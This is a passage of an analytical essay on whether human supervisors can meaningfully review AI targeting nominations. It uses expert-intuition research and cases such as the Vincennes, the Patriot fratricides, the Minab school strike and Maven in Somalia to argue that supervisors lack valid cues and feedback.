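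Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The tasks that experts did well tended to be predictable and repetitive, with good feedback and static subject matter, while those they did badly tended to involve predicting what people would do.

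Photo interpreters and intelligence analysts both contribute to targeting, but they ended up on opposite lists. A photo interpreter decides whether a shape on the ground is a tank or a tractor. The picture doesn't change, tanks of one type look alike, and a sharper photograph or a site visit can show which it was. An intelligence analyst may have to decide what a group of people is planning. The people move and hide what they are doing, and the truth may come out years later or never.

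Lists of whole occupations are too coarse, though. Kahneman and Klein think experts normally have real skill in some tasks of their job and none in others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. An auditor may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Intelligence analysts can also be skilled at part of their work. Johnston argues in *Reducing Analytic Error* that experts beat novices at recognising patterns and solving problems, but that their forecasts are unreliable.

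Photo interpreters' skill has limits too. Learning to tell a rocket launcher from a lorry does not teach someone to tell who is driving the lorry. Shanteau's category was also drawn from older work with photographs. An analyst who watches live drone video of people walking between houses is judging behaviour, which belongs with the tasks Shanteau listed as ones that experts perform poorly.

Kahneman worried most about people who apply knowledge that serves them well in one task to another. The analyst in his example knows a great deal about a conflict and has had plenty of feedback on short-term questions, and so feels equally qualified to answer long-term ones, where feedback is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. Klein was more interested in experts who recognise when a case is unfamiliar, which he counted as a mark of real expertise. Both accepted that experts and observers find it hard to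 identify the limits of an expert's skill.

### Which parts of war have valid cues

Kahneman and Klein name poker and warfare as environments that are both highly valid and substantially uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but good play reliably improves the odds. Kahneman and Klein give no example from war, and their claim is probably true of only some parts of warfare.

Expert intuition is most trustworthy in tactics. The range of a gun, the time it takes to cross open ground and the kind of bend in a road that suits an ambush stay fairly constant, and soldiers see the results of their choices within hours. Some routine identification also qualifies, such as knowing how friendly jets look on radar when they return every day. Long-term political forecasts, such as what an enemy government will do in two years, are at the other extreme, and Kahneman and Klein assign them roughly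 zero validity.

Judging who somebody is, or what they intend, falls somewhere between. The comparison with poker is weaker here because poker players can bluff but can't change the deck, and they often see the hidden cards at the end of a hand. An enemy who works out which sign gives them away can stop showing it, or can copy the signs of civilians. In the Persian Gulf in the 1980s, Iraqi aircraft flying to attack ships followed airline routes. Iranian military aircraft sometimes did too, and transmitted the same kinds of identification code as airliners. A cue that was valid one month could be useless or misleading the next.

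### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield the Iranian military shared with airlines. The airliner was 27 minutes late on a half-hour flight to Dubai. It climbed for seven minutes, staying inside its assigned corridor, before two missiles from the ship hit it at 13,500 feet. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes.

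Soon after the airliner took off, an operator saw a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His receiver was still pointed at the airfield, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the big display. The ship's computer recorded only the airliner's own code, a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. One officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial flight, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. At about 15 miles a petty officer began to call out that the aircraft was descending, and within 20 to 30 seconds Rogers decided to fire.

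Investigators never fully explained the false reports that the airliner was descending. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the petty officer was convinced that the contact was an attacking fighter and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, instead attributes the reports to a change of track numbers. The computer had given the airliner a new number and assigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet, not the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, also explores this possibility.

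The investigators' timeline partly supports the mix-up. In the last minutes, an operator briefly selected track 4474, an aircraft flying at 448 knots. The ship's report afterwards gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been flying at about 380. Both explanations could be partly right, since a crew that already believed the aircraft was an F-14 would have had little reason to question a speed that fit that belief.

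The crew's confidence rested on the sort of evidence that Kahneman and Klein warn about. Several people thought the ship's signals intelligence room had independently reported an F-14, but the operator there denied it. Three others backed up the reports of descent, though it isn't clear that they reached that view independently. Rogers's main air-defence adviser had the altitude on a console in front of him but passed on the petty officer's reports without checking them. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

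Several of the cues that Rogers relied on were weak. He was suspicious because the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of the corridor and the airliners he had seen kept to the middle, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. He also gave weight to the aircraft's failure to answer warnings. According to Cox, seven of the ten warnings went out on the military distress frequency, and crews arriving in the Gulf had been briefed that commercial aircraft wouldn't answer on it.

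The steady climb was a better cue, though the senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much it mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought knowing the correct altitude would probably not have changed the decision, because the aircraft was still close enough to attack. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last false report might have been pivotal. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

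At least one officer nearby judged the aircraft correctly. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides about 18 miles away, saw it climbing steadily and detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from an F-14. Cox writes that he judged it to be an airliner, while the investigators recorded only that he judged it to be no threat. He assumed that the more advanced Vincennes had better information and didn't share his assessment. His task was easier, because his ship wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't flying towards it.

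The Vincennes crew was well trained by the Navy's measures, with top readiness ratings. In February they took part in an exercise that simulated escorting tankers through the Gulf under attack by missiles, terrorist aircraft, small boats and swimmers. The Navy then sent the ship to the Gulf early, so it missed two further exercises that ships normally did before going there. In May, off the Philippines, the crew fired two missiles successfully and defended the ship against a mock strike by 17 aircraft, which they had to pick out from ordinary air traffic. The next day they reviewed a reconstruction of the exercise with the Air Force and Marine units that had flown against them.

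The crew's feedback was close to ideal, but it was for a different task. In the mock strike, they told friend from attacker mainly by a secure identification signal that friendly military aircraft transmit. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner transmits that signal, so it could not help the crew tell them apart on 3 July. Hogarth and his co-authors describe this kind of mismatch between learning and use.

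Five weeks of patrols in the Gulf probably didn't fill the gap. From early June to early July, US ships there challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial, although more than a thousand airline flights crossed the area every week. Someone who learned from those challenges would expect an aircraft worth challenging to be military. If it then turned away, the crew could easily conclude that they had warned off an attacker, whatever the pilot had been doing.

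In describing the ship's training and patrols, the investigators mention no occasion when the crew had to decide whether a silent aircraft coming out of Iran was a fighter or an airliner, and then learned whether they were right. The crew had also never been in combat. About 25 minutes after firing, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. Almost eight hours after the missiles hit, the task force was still reporting a "probable F-14", and noted in the same message that Iran Air Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai.

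## What could show a supervisor that a nomination is wrong?

The steady climb of Iran Air Flight 655 was a valid cue, and the crew of the Vincennes had it on their screens throughout. A supervisor approving a machine's nomination also needs cues that differ between sound and false nominations, either on the screen or already in mind when deciding. Approving a strike on a man in a house means accepting that the building is correctly labelled, the man is a fighter, the strike will not kill too many civilians, the data are recent enough, and the software is working. An error in any of these can kill the wrong people, and different cues would reveal each one.

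### The parts of an approval

A supervisor has the best cues when the target is an object. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that when a classifier labels a shape in a field as a tank, a person can check the sensor data. Tanks of one type share a shape, a size and a heat pattern, which fits Shanteau's finding that photo interpreters are among the experts who perform well. The supervisor can see these cues only if the system shows good-quality footage that includes the surroundings. A tight crop around a vehicle removes the farmyard or scrap heap that would have raised a doubt. Shape can also mislead, because an enemy can build decoys and a launcher that burned out last week may still look like a launcher.

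Signs that a person is a fighter are much weaker. Under the law of armed conflict, a civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a picture rarely shows whether someone is doing so. A man firing at soldiers is a clear case, but a man carrying a rifle is not in a country where farmers carry them.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, illustrates the problem in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but provides little other detail, so soldiers have to judge every white van in the area by how it moves, when, and near what. In an example with invented numbers, 5 of every 1,000 white vans carry explosives. Four of those 5 circle a checkpoint before approaching it, and so do 50 of the 995 harmless vans, whose drivers are lost or looking for parking. Circling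 is a valid cue because it is about 16 times as common among the dangerous vans, but only 4 of the 54 circling vans are dangerous, so a supervisor who approved strikes based on circling alone would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

A nomination drawn from phone records gives the supervisor even less to judge by. Evidence of the mistakes reported for Lavender, such as an inherited phone or a shared name, may well be in recordings of calls, in address records or in the memory of someone who has met the man, but an analyst would need minutes or hours to gather it. An officer with a name, a score and 20 seconds is unlikely to see any of it. Pfaff makes a similar point about software that interprets an enemy's intentions. Operators often have nothing real to compare its output with, or nothing they can reach, so they judge it by how well it fits their own experience. That is a weak test if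 most of their experience consists of earlier nominations.

Whether civilians are present is easier to judge, given time. Children leaving a building at noon or laundry on a roof are good evidence. But a short clip that shows no such signs proves very little, because the camera doesn't show people indoors. Someone has to watch long enough to learn the daily pattern of the place. The screen may instead show an estimate of civilian deaths from a separate calculation with its own inputs. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that figures like this can reduce a legal and ethical judgment to arithmetic. In the United States, specialist teams told planners where civilians were concentrated and helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut those teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026).

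The age of the data should be the easiest thing to show. Images and database entries normally have dates, and a screen could display them beside the label. An old date is a valid cue that something may have changed, though it can't show what. It also helps less if nearly every entry is years old, because people tend to stop noticing a warning that appears on most targets.

A software fault usually shows up only across many nominations. The number of launchers might jump overnight, or candidates might cluster along the edge of one satellite image. Someone watching the totals could see such patterns, but a supervisor who opens nominations one at a time can't. Santoro would have operators watch the totals instead of vetoing single targets, as part of a larger proposal to move human judgment to the design stage. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein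 of the Carnegie Endowment gives a reason for such monitoring. He argues that machines now do so much of the work of combining intelligence that a design flaw easily leads to outsized problems.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Some nominations are false because the software misreads good data, for example by labelling a drainpipe as a gun barrel. Others are false because the data is wrong, even though the software processes it correctly. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a clinic, the software will treat it as a barracks.

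A supervisor can catch a misreading by looking at the same data, however odd the error. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a school bus by amounts too small for a person to see. A classifier that had labelled the original correctly labelled the altered version an ostrich, though a person would still have seen a bus.

People are bad at anticipating a machine's errors, which is a problem when there is no picture to look at. Someone who works beside a human analyst learns how that analyst goes wrong, perhaps by getting careless late in a shift or by identifying too many objects as launchers. The analyst may also sound hesitant when guessing. A classifier presents its errors in the same format as its correct labels, and its confidence score can be high even for an object unlike anything in its training data. A score built from hundreds of details of phone use could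 be wrong because a family shares one phone, and the nomination would look just like a correct one. A software update may also change which errors the system makes, so a supervisor who had learned the old ones would have to start again.

When the data behind a nomination are wrong, examining them more closely doesn't help. The supervisor agrees with the nomination for the same reason the software produced it, and mistakes that agreement for confirmation. Dorsey notes that people often regard errors in decision-support software as non-critical because they presume human oversight will correct them. Supervisors can correct errors in the source data only if they have another source.

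### How good the cues have to be

Take again a list of 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are false, and give it to three supervisors:

| Supervisor | False nominations refused | Sound nominations refused | Approved | False among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Stops 10% of the false and 10% of the sound | 10 | 90 | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Stops 60% of the false and 10% of the sound | 60 | 90 | 850 | 40 (4.7%) |

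A supervisor who refuses a tenth of the correct nominations and a tenth of the mistaken ones does no better than one who refuses a tenth at random. Fewer people die by mistake, but only because there are fewer strikes, and each strike is as likely to be a mistake as before. Out of 1,000 nominations, this supervisor refuses 100, which an inspector who counted refusals might take for vigilance.

The odds that an approved nomination is false equal the odds before review multiplied by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*), where *h* is the share of false nominations that the supervisor refuses and *f* is the share of sound ones refused. The odds before review are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. For the supervisor who refuses 60 percent of the false nominations and 10 percent of the sound ones, the multiplier is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A supervisor without valid cues can make *h* larger than *f* only by luck, so the multiplier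 stays near 1 however many nominations he or she refuses.

Stopping 60 percent of false nominations is a demanding standard. If half of them come from bad source data, a supervisor who sees only that data has grounds to refuse at most 50 of the 100. Even if the supervisor refused all 50 and no sound nominations, 50 of the 950 approvals, or 5.3 percent, would still be false.

Even good supervisors may also be wrong in most of their refusals. In the example, the best supervisor turned down 150 nominations, 90 of which were sound. Those 90 refusals would be disastrous if the targets were incoming missiles, but if they were warehouses, staff could look again the next day. Santoro argues that someone has to choose in advance how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid harming civilians, and that operators under time pressure can't make that choice consistently.

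### Santoro's dilemma

Santoro doubts that the supervisor can have useful cues that the software lacks, though people usually defend human approval by saying that a person can read the context and a program can't. Santoro argues that if the contextual cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If a case is too new for a model trained on extensive operational data, there is little reason to expect a single stressed operator to do better. On this argument, the person's veto is an unreliable safeguard in both cases.

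The argument works well against a defence that relies on unspoken expertise. Michael Riley couldn't correctly explain how he recognised the missile from HMS Gloucester, but that wouldn't stop engineers from building his skill into a classifier, because nobody would have to put the rule into words. The engineers would need enough correctly labelled examples, though, and Silkworm attacks on warships are rare.

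The words "in principle" weaken the argument. A supervisor works with the software installed today, and for now only a person can use a cue that engineers could add next year. Santoro is probably right that models will eventually learn most visual cues to what an object is. That is a reason to improve the software, but it doesn't show that a supervisor is useless in the meantime.

Santoro's point about new cases is weaker still, because a supervisor doesn't have to solve a new case. Often they can refuse the nomination or ask for another image, which only requires noticing that something is unfamiliar. Klein counted that ability as a mark of real expertise. But engineers can also build software that flags unfamiliar inputs, and refusing is a poor response to an incoming missile.

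The best reply to Santoro, who writes about an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", is that some supervisors know more than the system. An officer may have heard over the radio that an aid convoy has changed its route. Another may have patrolled the street last month and know that the men on the roof repair water tanks. Even a better model would lack these facts unless someone gave them to it.

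This reply doesn't help a supervisor hundreds of miles away who knows the street only from the screen. Software also reduces the number of people who might know something relevant. Pfaff cites a 2024 report that the fire support staff of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people for work that had needed significantly more during the Iraq War. Getting outside information takes time, so in a 20-second approval the supervisor can add only what he or she already knows. A quick approval is therefore most defensible when the supervisor has recent knowledge of the place from another source.

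### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system whose software sorts radar tracks into aircraft and various kinds of missile. On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent a signal to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed its pilot.

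The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to use. The Patriot crew had trained on generic threats but not on spotting false alarms. Their own communications equipment had not arrived, so they knew less about what else was in the air. If they had waited a little, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

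The case partly supports Santoro. The crew had much the same inputs as the software, and engineers could have tightened the criteria before the war. But other people in the coalition knew that the Tornado was on its way home, and a battery with better communications might have learned this in time. Riley, on HMS Gloucester, had about as long to decide, but no software had identified the blip for him.

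### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school building in Minab, although information that would have prevented the strike had existed for years. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 students were there and that at least 165 people died. O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November, so most of what the public knows about the decision comes from officials talking to reporters.

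The school had once stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the site had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The Chinese news article *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026) relays reports in which US officials said that commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The school also had its own website.

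An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but the note went into a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, treats the missed note and the disconnected systems as the two central failures. Santoro could fairly say that the armed forces should have given the software this information, but the people reviewing the target apparently didn't have it either.

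A person with a recent picture can recognise a school playground without any expertise. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers would normally have checked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had looked odd, they would usually have asked for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. But reviewers with outdated information who didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked for the comparison.

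In July, sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A CNN report carried by KEYT attributes the decision to senior commanders, who were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the easiest cue to show, an alert that the intelligence was outdated, reached someone who chose speed over checking it. It remains unclear whether the reviewers of this target saw a warning.

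Accounts of AI's role conflict. In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed people outright. They said the compound was probably on a list that US Central Command had built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

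Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that by September, investigators were citing reliance on AI-assisted targeting, along with outdated intelligence and old imagery. Officials said some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

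Most of these accounts could be true together. If planners loaded an old list into Maven, it could recommend the school while working as designed. The software would then have contributed by speeding an old mistake towards a strike and by leading some staff to believe that it had already checked the data. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

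Minab also bears on Santoro's dilemma. The cues were regular enough for software to detect, since comparing images is a standard computer vision task, but the building was still struck. A supervisor with a recent photograph and a minute to look at it could probably have stopped the strike without any special skill, but one who saw only a location and an old label could not have worked out from experience that the building was now a school.

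## Do supervisors find out afterwards whether a nomination was right?

The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab could learn from the news what they had hit. Supervisors rarely find out about targeting mistakes so quickly or so clearly, yet reliable intuition depends on feedback that is quick, clear and independent of the judgment it tests. A supervisor who approves a thousand nominations gets plenty of practice, but what they learn from it depends on what they hear afterwards.

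### What a damage assessment answers

After a strike, armies estimate what it did to the target, a process called *battle damage assessment*. In US doctrine, intelligence staff do most of this, using information from the units that carried out the attack. They first assess the physical damage, such as whether the bomb hit the building and how much of it collapsed. Then they judge whether the target still works, because a damaged radar may be transmitting again by evening. They also assess the effect on the system the target belonged to, such as whether losing one radar opened a gap in the enemy's air defences.

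A drone overhead can show the physical damage within minutes, once the smoke clears. A satellite may not pass over until the next day. Evidence that a command post no longer works can take weeks to build up, because analysts have to notice that its calls and orders have stopped. The results go to the staff who decide whether to attack the target again and what to attack next. Some supervisors belong to that staff, while others have by then moved on to the next nomination or gone home at the end of a tour.

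According to the encyclopedia article *Battle damage assessment*, guidance from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff requires assessors to establish whether the weapon had the desired effect, how far the effect reached, whether there was collateral damage to report, and whether the strike met the commander's objectives. Assessors also pass on evidence about how well the weapon worked and whether to attack again. The article's list of questions does not include whether the target was what the nomination claimed.

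Suppose the software labels a grain store as an arms depot, a supervisor approves the strike and a bomb flattens the store. Assessors would accurately report a direct hit, a collapsed building and a target out of action. An alert analyst might notice that nothing inside exploded, as rockets usually would, but an empty depot wouldn't explode either. "Target destroyed" doesn't show whether the building was an arms depot, so a supervisor who takes it as confirmation learns to trust the label without evidence that it was right.

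Supervisors get even less feedback on nominations of people. A silent phone or a funeral can show that a man on the list is dead, but not that he belonged there. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the Israeli army had even stopped checking whether strikes on low-ranking men marked by software had killed their targets. The army disputes Abraham's account of Lavender more generally. It did compare several hundred of the system's names with other intelligence before authorising wide use, but officers could not learn from that whether their own later approvals were right.

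### What assessors miss from the air

Civilians die in military attacks in two main ways, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for the US Joint Staff by Larry Lewis, the former adviser whom O'Connor quotes on false assumptions. Some are near a real enemy when the weapon lands. Others are mistaken for the enemy, as when an aircraft attacks men digging beside a military road who turn out to have no hostile purpose. Misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, but the US military had put more effort into limiting the damage around real targets.

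A force can learn from its mistakes only if it notices them. Lewis found that reliable numbers for civilian casualties in Afghanistan existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, after the NATO-led force had set up reporting procedures and a staff to count them. Air strikes caused the deadliest incidents and tended to be harder to assess.

In 90 percent of the cases analysed in an unpublished Defense Department study, the first assessments from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later identified. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* takes the figure from a report by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, and the Human Rights Institute at Columbia Law School. It doesn't mean that 90 percent of air strikes harmed civilians, because the study looked at cases where somebody had gone to the site and found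 casualties. The number of cases is not public. The figure is still the closest thing to a measure of how often aerial assessment detects civilian casualties, and it implies a very low rate.

Part of the reason is that assessors often look through the same kind of camera that supervisors used before the strike. In March 2017, a US aircraft dropped one guided bomb on two Islamic State snipers on the second storey of a building in Mosul. Iraqi and US forces had watched the building closely without realising that civilians were sheltering in it. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had stored there, and the building collapsed. From the air, the strike looked like a precise hit on the intended target. Finding the bodies on the lower floors took a visit to the site, and identifying them took conversations with relatives. The United States eventually accepted that it had killed 105 civilians,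 according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The nomination was right about the snipers but wrong about who else was in the building.

Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia analysed 228 official US investigations of alleged civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in only 16 percent of them, or about 36 cases, and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent, or about 49. They interviewed military witnesses regularly. Some sites were no doubt too dangerous to reach. But the question that matters most to a supervisor is whether a dead man was a fighter, and relatives and neighbours are often the only people who know. Investigators who don't interview them are least able to answer it.

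Journalists who visited strike sites found far more civilian deaths than the military had acknowledged. In a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal examined nearly 150 coalition air strikes in Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In 2021, Khan published a review of more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had counted misidentification as a factor in only 4 percent of casualty cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The visited sites were not a random sample, so the actual gap may be smaller. Khan also found that the files rarely documented any attempt to identify causes or lessons.

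After 2009, successive commanders in Afghanistan tracked civilian casualties, looked for their causes and rewrote their guidance, and the casualties caused by the NATO-led force fell. Lewis found no apparent harm to the mission and no apparent rise in friendly losses. The improvement came largely from new rules and training, though, and better rules do not in themselves make an individual officer better at spotting a false nomination.

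### Errors that never reach the supervisor

Even if every strike were assessed perfectly, supervisors would not learn whether most of their refusals were right. When a house isn't bombed, nobody inspects it to find out whether the man living there was a fighter. Occasionally a later event shows that a refusal was a mistake, as when a launcher that a supervisor refused to target fires the next night. Such events can't show that a refusal was correct, so supervisors almost never find out when they have rightly refused a false nomination.

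This gap also prevents anyone from measuring a supervisor's skill. In the earlier example, the best supervisor refused 150 nominations and approved 850, of which 40 were false. Inspectors who visited all 850 sites would find the 40 errors, but they could not tell whether the refusals had removed any false nominations, because a supervisor who refused 150 at random from a list with fewer false nominations would have produced the same results. Nobody can calculate *h* or *f*, the shares of false and sound nominations refused, from the strikes alone.

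A false nomination can also look correct in the records if the dead count as fighters unless somebody proves otherwise. Similarly, Hogarth's physician seemed to predict typhoid correctly because he infected the patients himself. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The Intercept (2019) found that the US military had classed a person killed in a strike in Somalia as a terrorist without explaining why, and apparently without describing that person as associated with the armed group al-Shabaab. If engineers train targeting software on past strikes and treat each recorded fighter as a correct example, the error will carry over into new nominations.

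The choice of what to count has the same effect. The Pentagon's total of 153 civilians killed in 2025 leaves out everyone who died in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). By July 2026 those strikes had killed more than 220 people, whom the administration describes as "narco-terrorists". An officer who approved one of them would find no errors in the annual report.

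Even when someone establishes what a strike did, the findings may not reach the person who approved it. In a 2022 assessment of the department's civilian-casualty policies, RAND, a US research institute, concluded that the department was not sharing the lessons of these cases. Lewis had described the same failure nine years earlier. Lessons from shootings at checkpoints in Iraq did not reach US forces in Afghanistan, and lessons from air strikes in Afghanistan did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011. An article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund quotes a man who took part in a US operation in Somalia and watched it on live video. He knew it had killed civilians as well as two members of al-Shabaab, and he expected to go before a board, but "nothing came of it".

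Official findings also arrive late. In August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that three strikes in Yemen in the spring of 2025 had killed 5, 80 and 68 civilians. By then, many of the officers who had approved them would have changed jobs. Airwars had referred all three cases to the military. It had documented at least 30 incidents in that seven-week campaign in which civilians died, so the Pentagon accepted about one in ten. The three included the two largest incidents, as one would expect, because the deaths of many port workers are much harder to overlook than deaths in the small strikes that make up most of a supervisor's work.

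Even an accepted finding may reveal little about whether the nomination was right. Most of the 80 people who died at the port of Ras Isa worked there, and the port was the intended target. Human Rights Watch called the attack an apparent war crime. The dispute is over whether attacking the port was lawful given the deaths, and nobody suggests that the software or an analyst mistook something else for a port.

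### Two errors in a thousand

An example with assumed numbers shows how these losses add up. A supervisor approves 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are false. Assessors find 10 of the false ones, and one finding in five gets back to the supervisor, who therefore hears of 2 of the 100 errors.

| Case | False approvals | Errors assessors find | Errors the supervisor hears of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 100 | 10 | 2 |
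| Supervisor makes half as many errors | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Assessors find half of all errors | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Assessors find half, and every finding returns | 100 | 50 | 50 |

On this evidence, the supervisor's error rate looks like 0.2 percent when it is really 10 percent. The supervisor may also have read several hundred reports of targets destroyed, including many of the false ones, and would honestly feel highly skilled.

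The supervisor also could not tell whether his or her judgment was improving. If each false approval has an independent 1-in-50 chance of being reported back, a supervisor who makes 100 errors will hear of none about 13 percent of the time, while one who makes 50 will hear of two or more about 26 percent of the time. The supervisor who makes more errors could therefore easily hear of fewer. If ten supervisors share the 1,000 approvals and the 100 errors equally, about eight of them will never hear of a mistake.

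The assumption that 100 of 1,000 approvals are false matches the error rate that officers gave for Lavender. The detection rate of 10 percent is close to the figure from the Afghan study and to the share of incidents in Yemen that the Pentagon accepted. But those figures concern dead civilians, and some strikes on false nominations destroy an empty building and kill nobody. The one-in-five return rate is a guess, because nobody has published a measure of how many findings return to the person who approved the nomination. Judging by the table, better detection would not be enough by itself. If half of all errors were found and one finding in five were returned, the supervisor would hear of only 10 of the 100 errors.

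A supervisor could learn something from two errors if they came with an explanation, for example that the address in the file was four years old. The supervisor might then usefully check the dates on every nomination. But that is a rule learned from an explained case, and the kind of recognition that Klein's fire commanders had takes many more cases to build.

### Barisha and Somalia

A strike involving targeting software can remain in dispute for years. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The men inside were farm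 labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. It is unclear whether the commander received any official verdict, and the only one known outside the military is that the strike harmed no civilians.

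At Barisha, the software correctly detected a vehicle. A person under pressure then made the fatal inference that the vehicle, about 300 metres from the raid, was a threat. Scoring the software on detection would count Barisha as a success, and relying on the military's ruling would count the commander's decision as correct, but neither score would show that the men were labourers.

Airwars, which published Shabibi's investigation jointly with The Intercept, also compared strikes attributed to US forces in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the comparison. Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the first period, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the second. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52,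 and the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

That comparison can't isolate the effect of the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the toll without the software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars couldn't compare them with the others, and the investigation called it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases.

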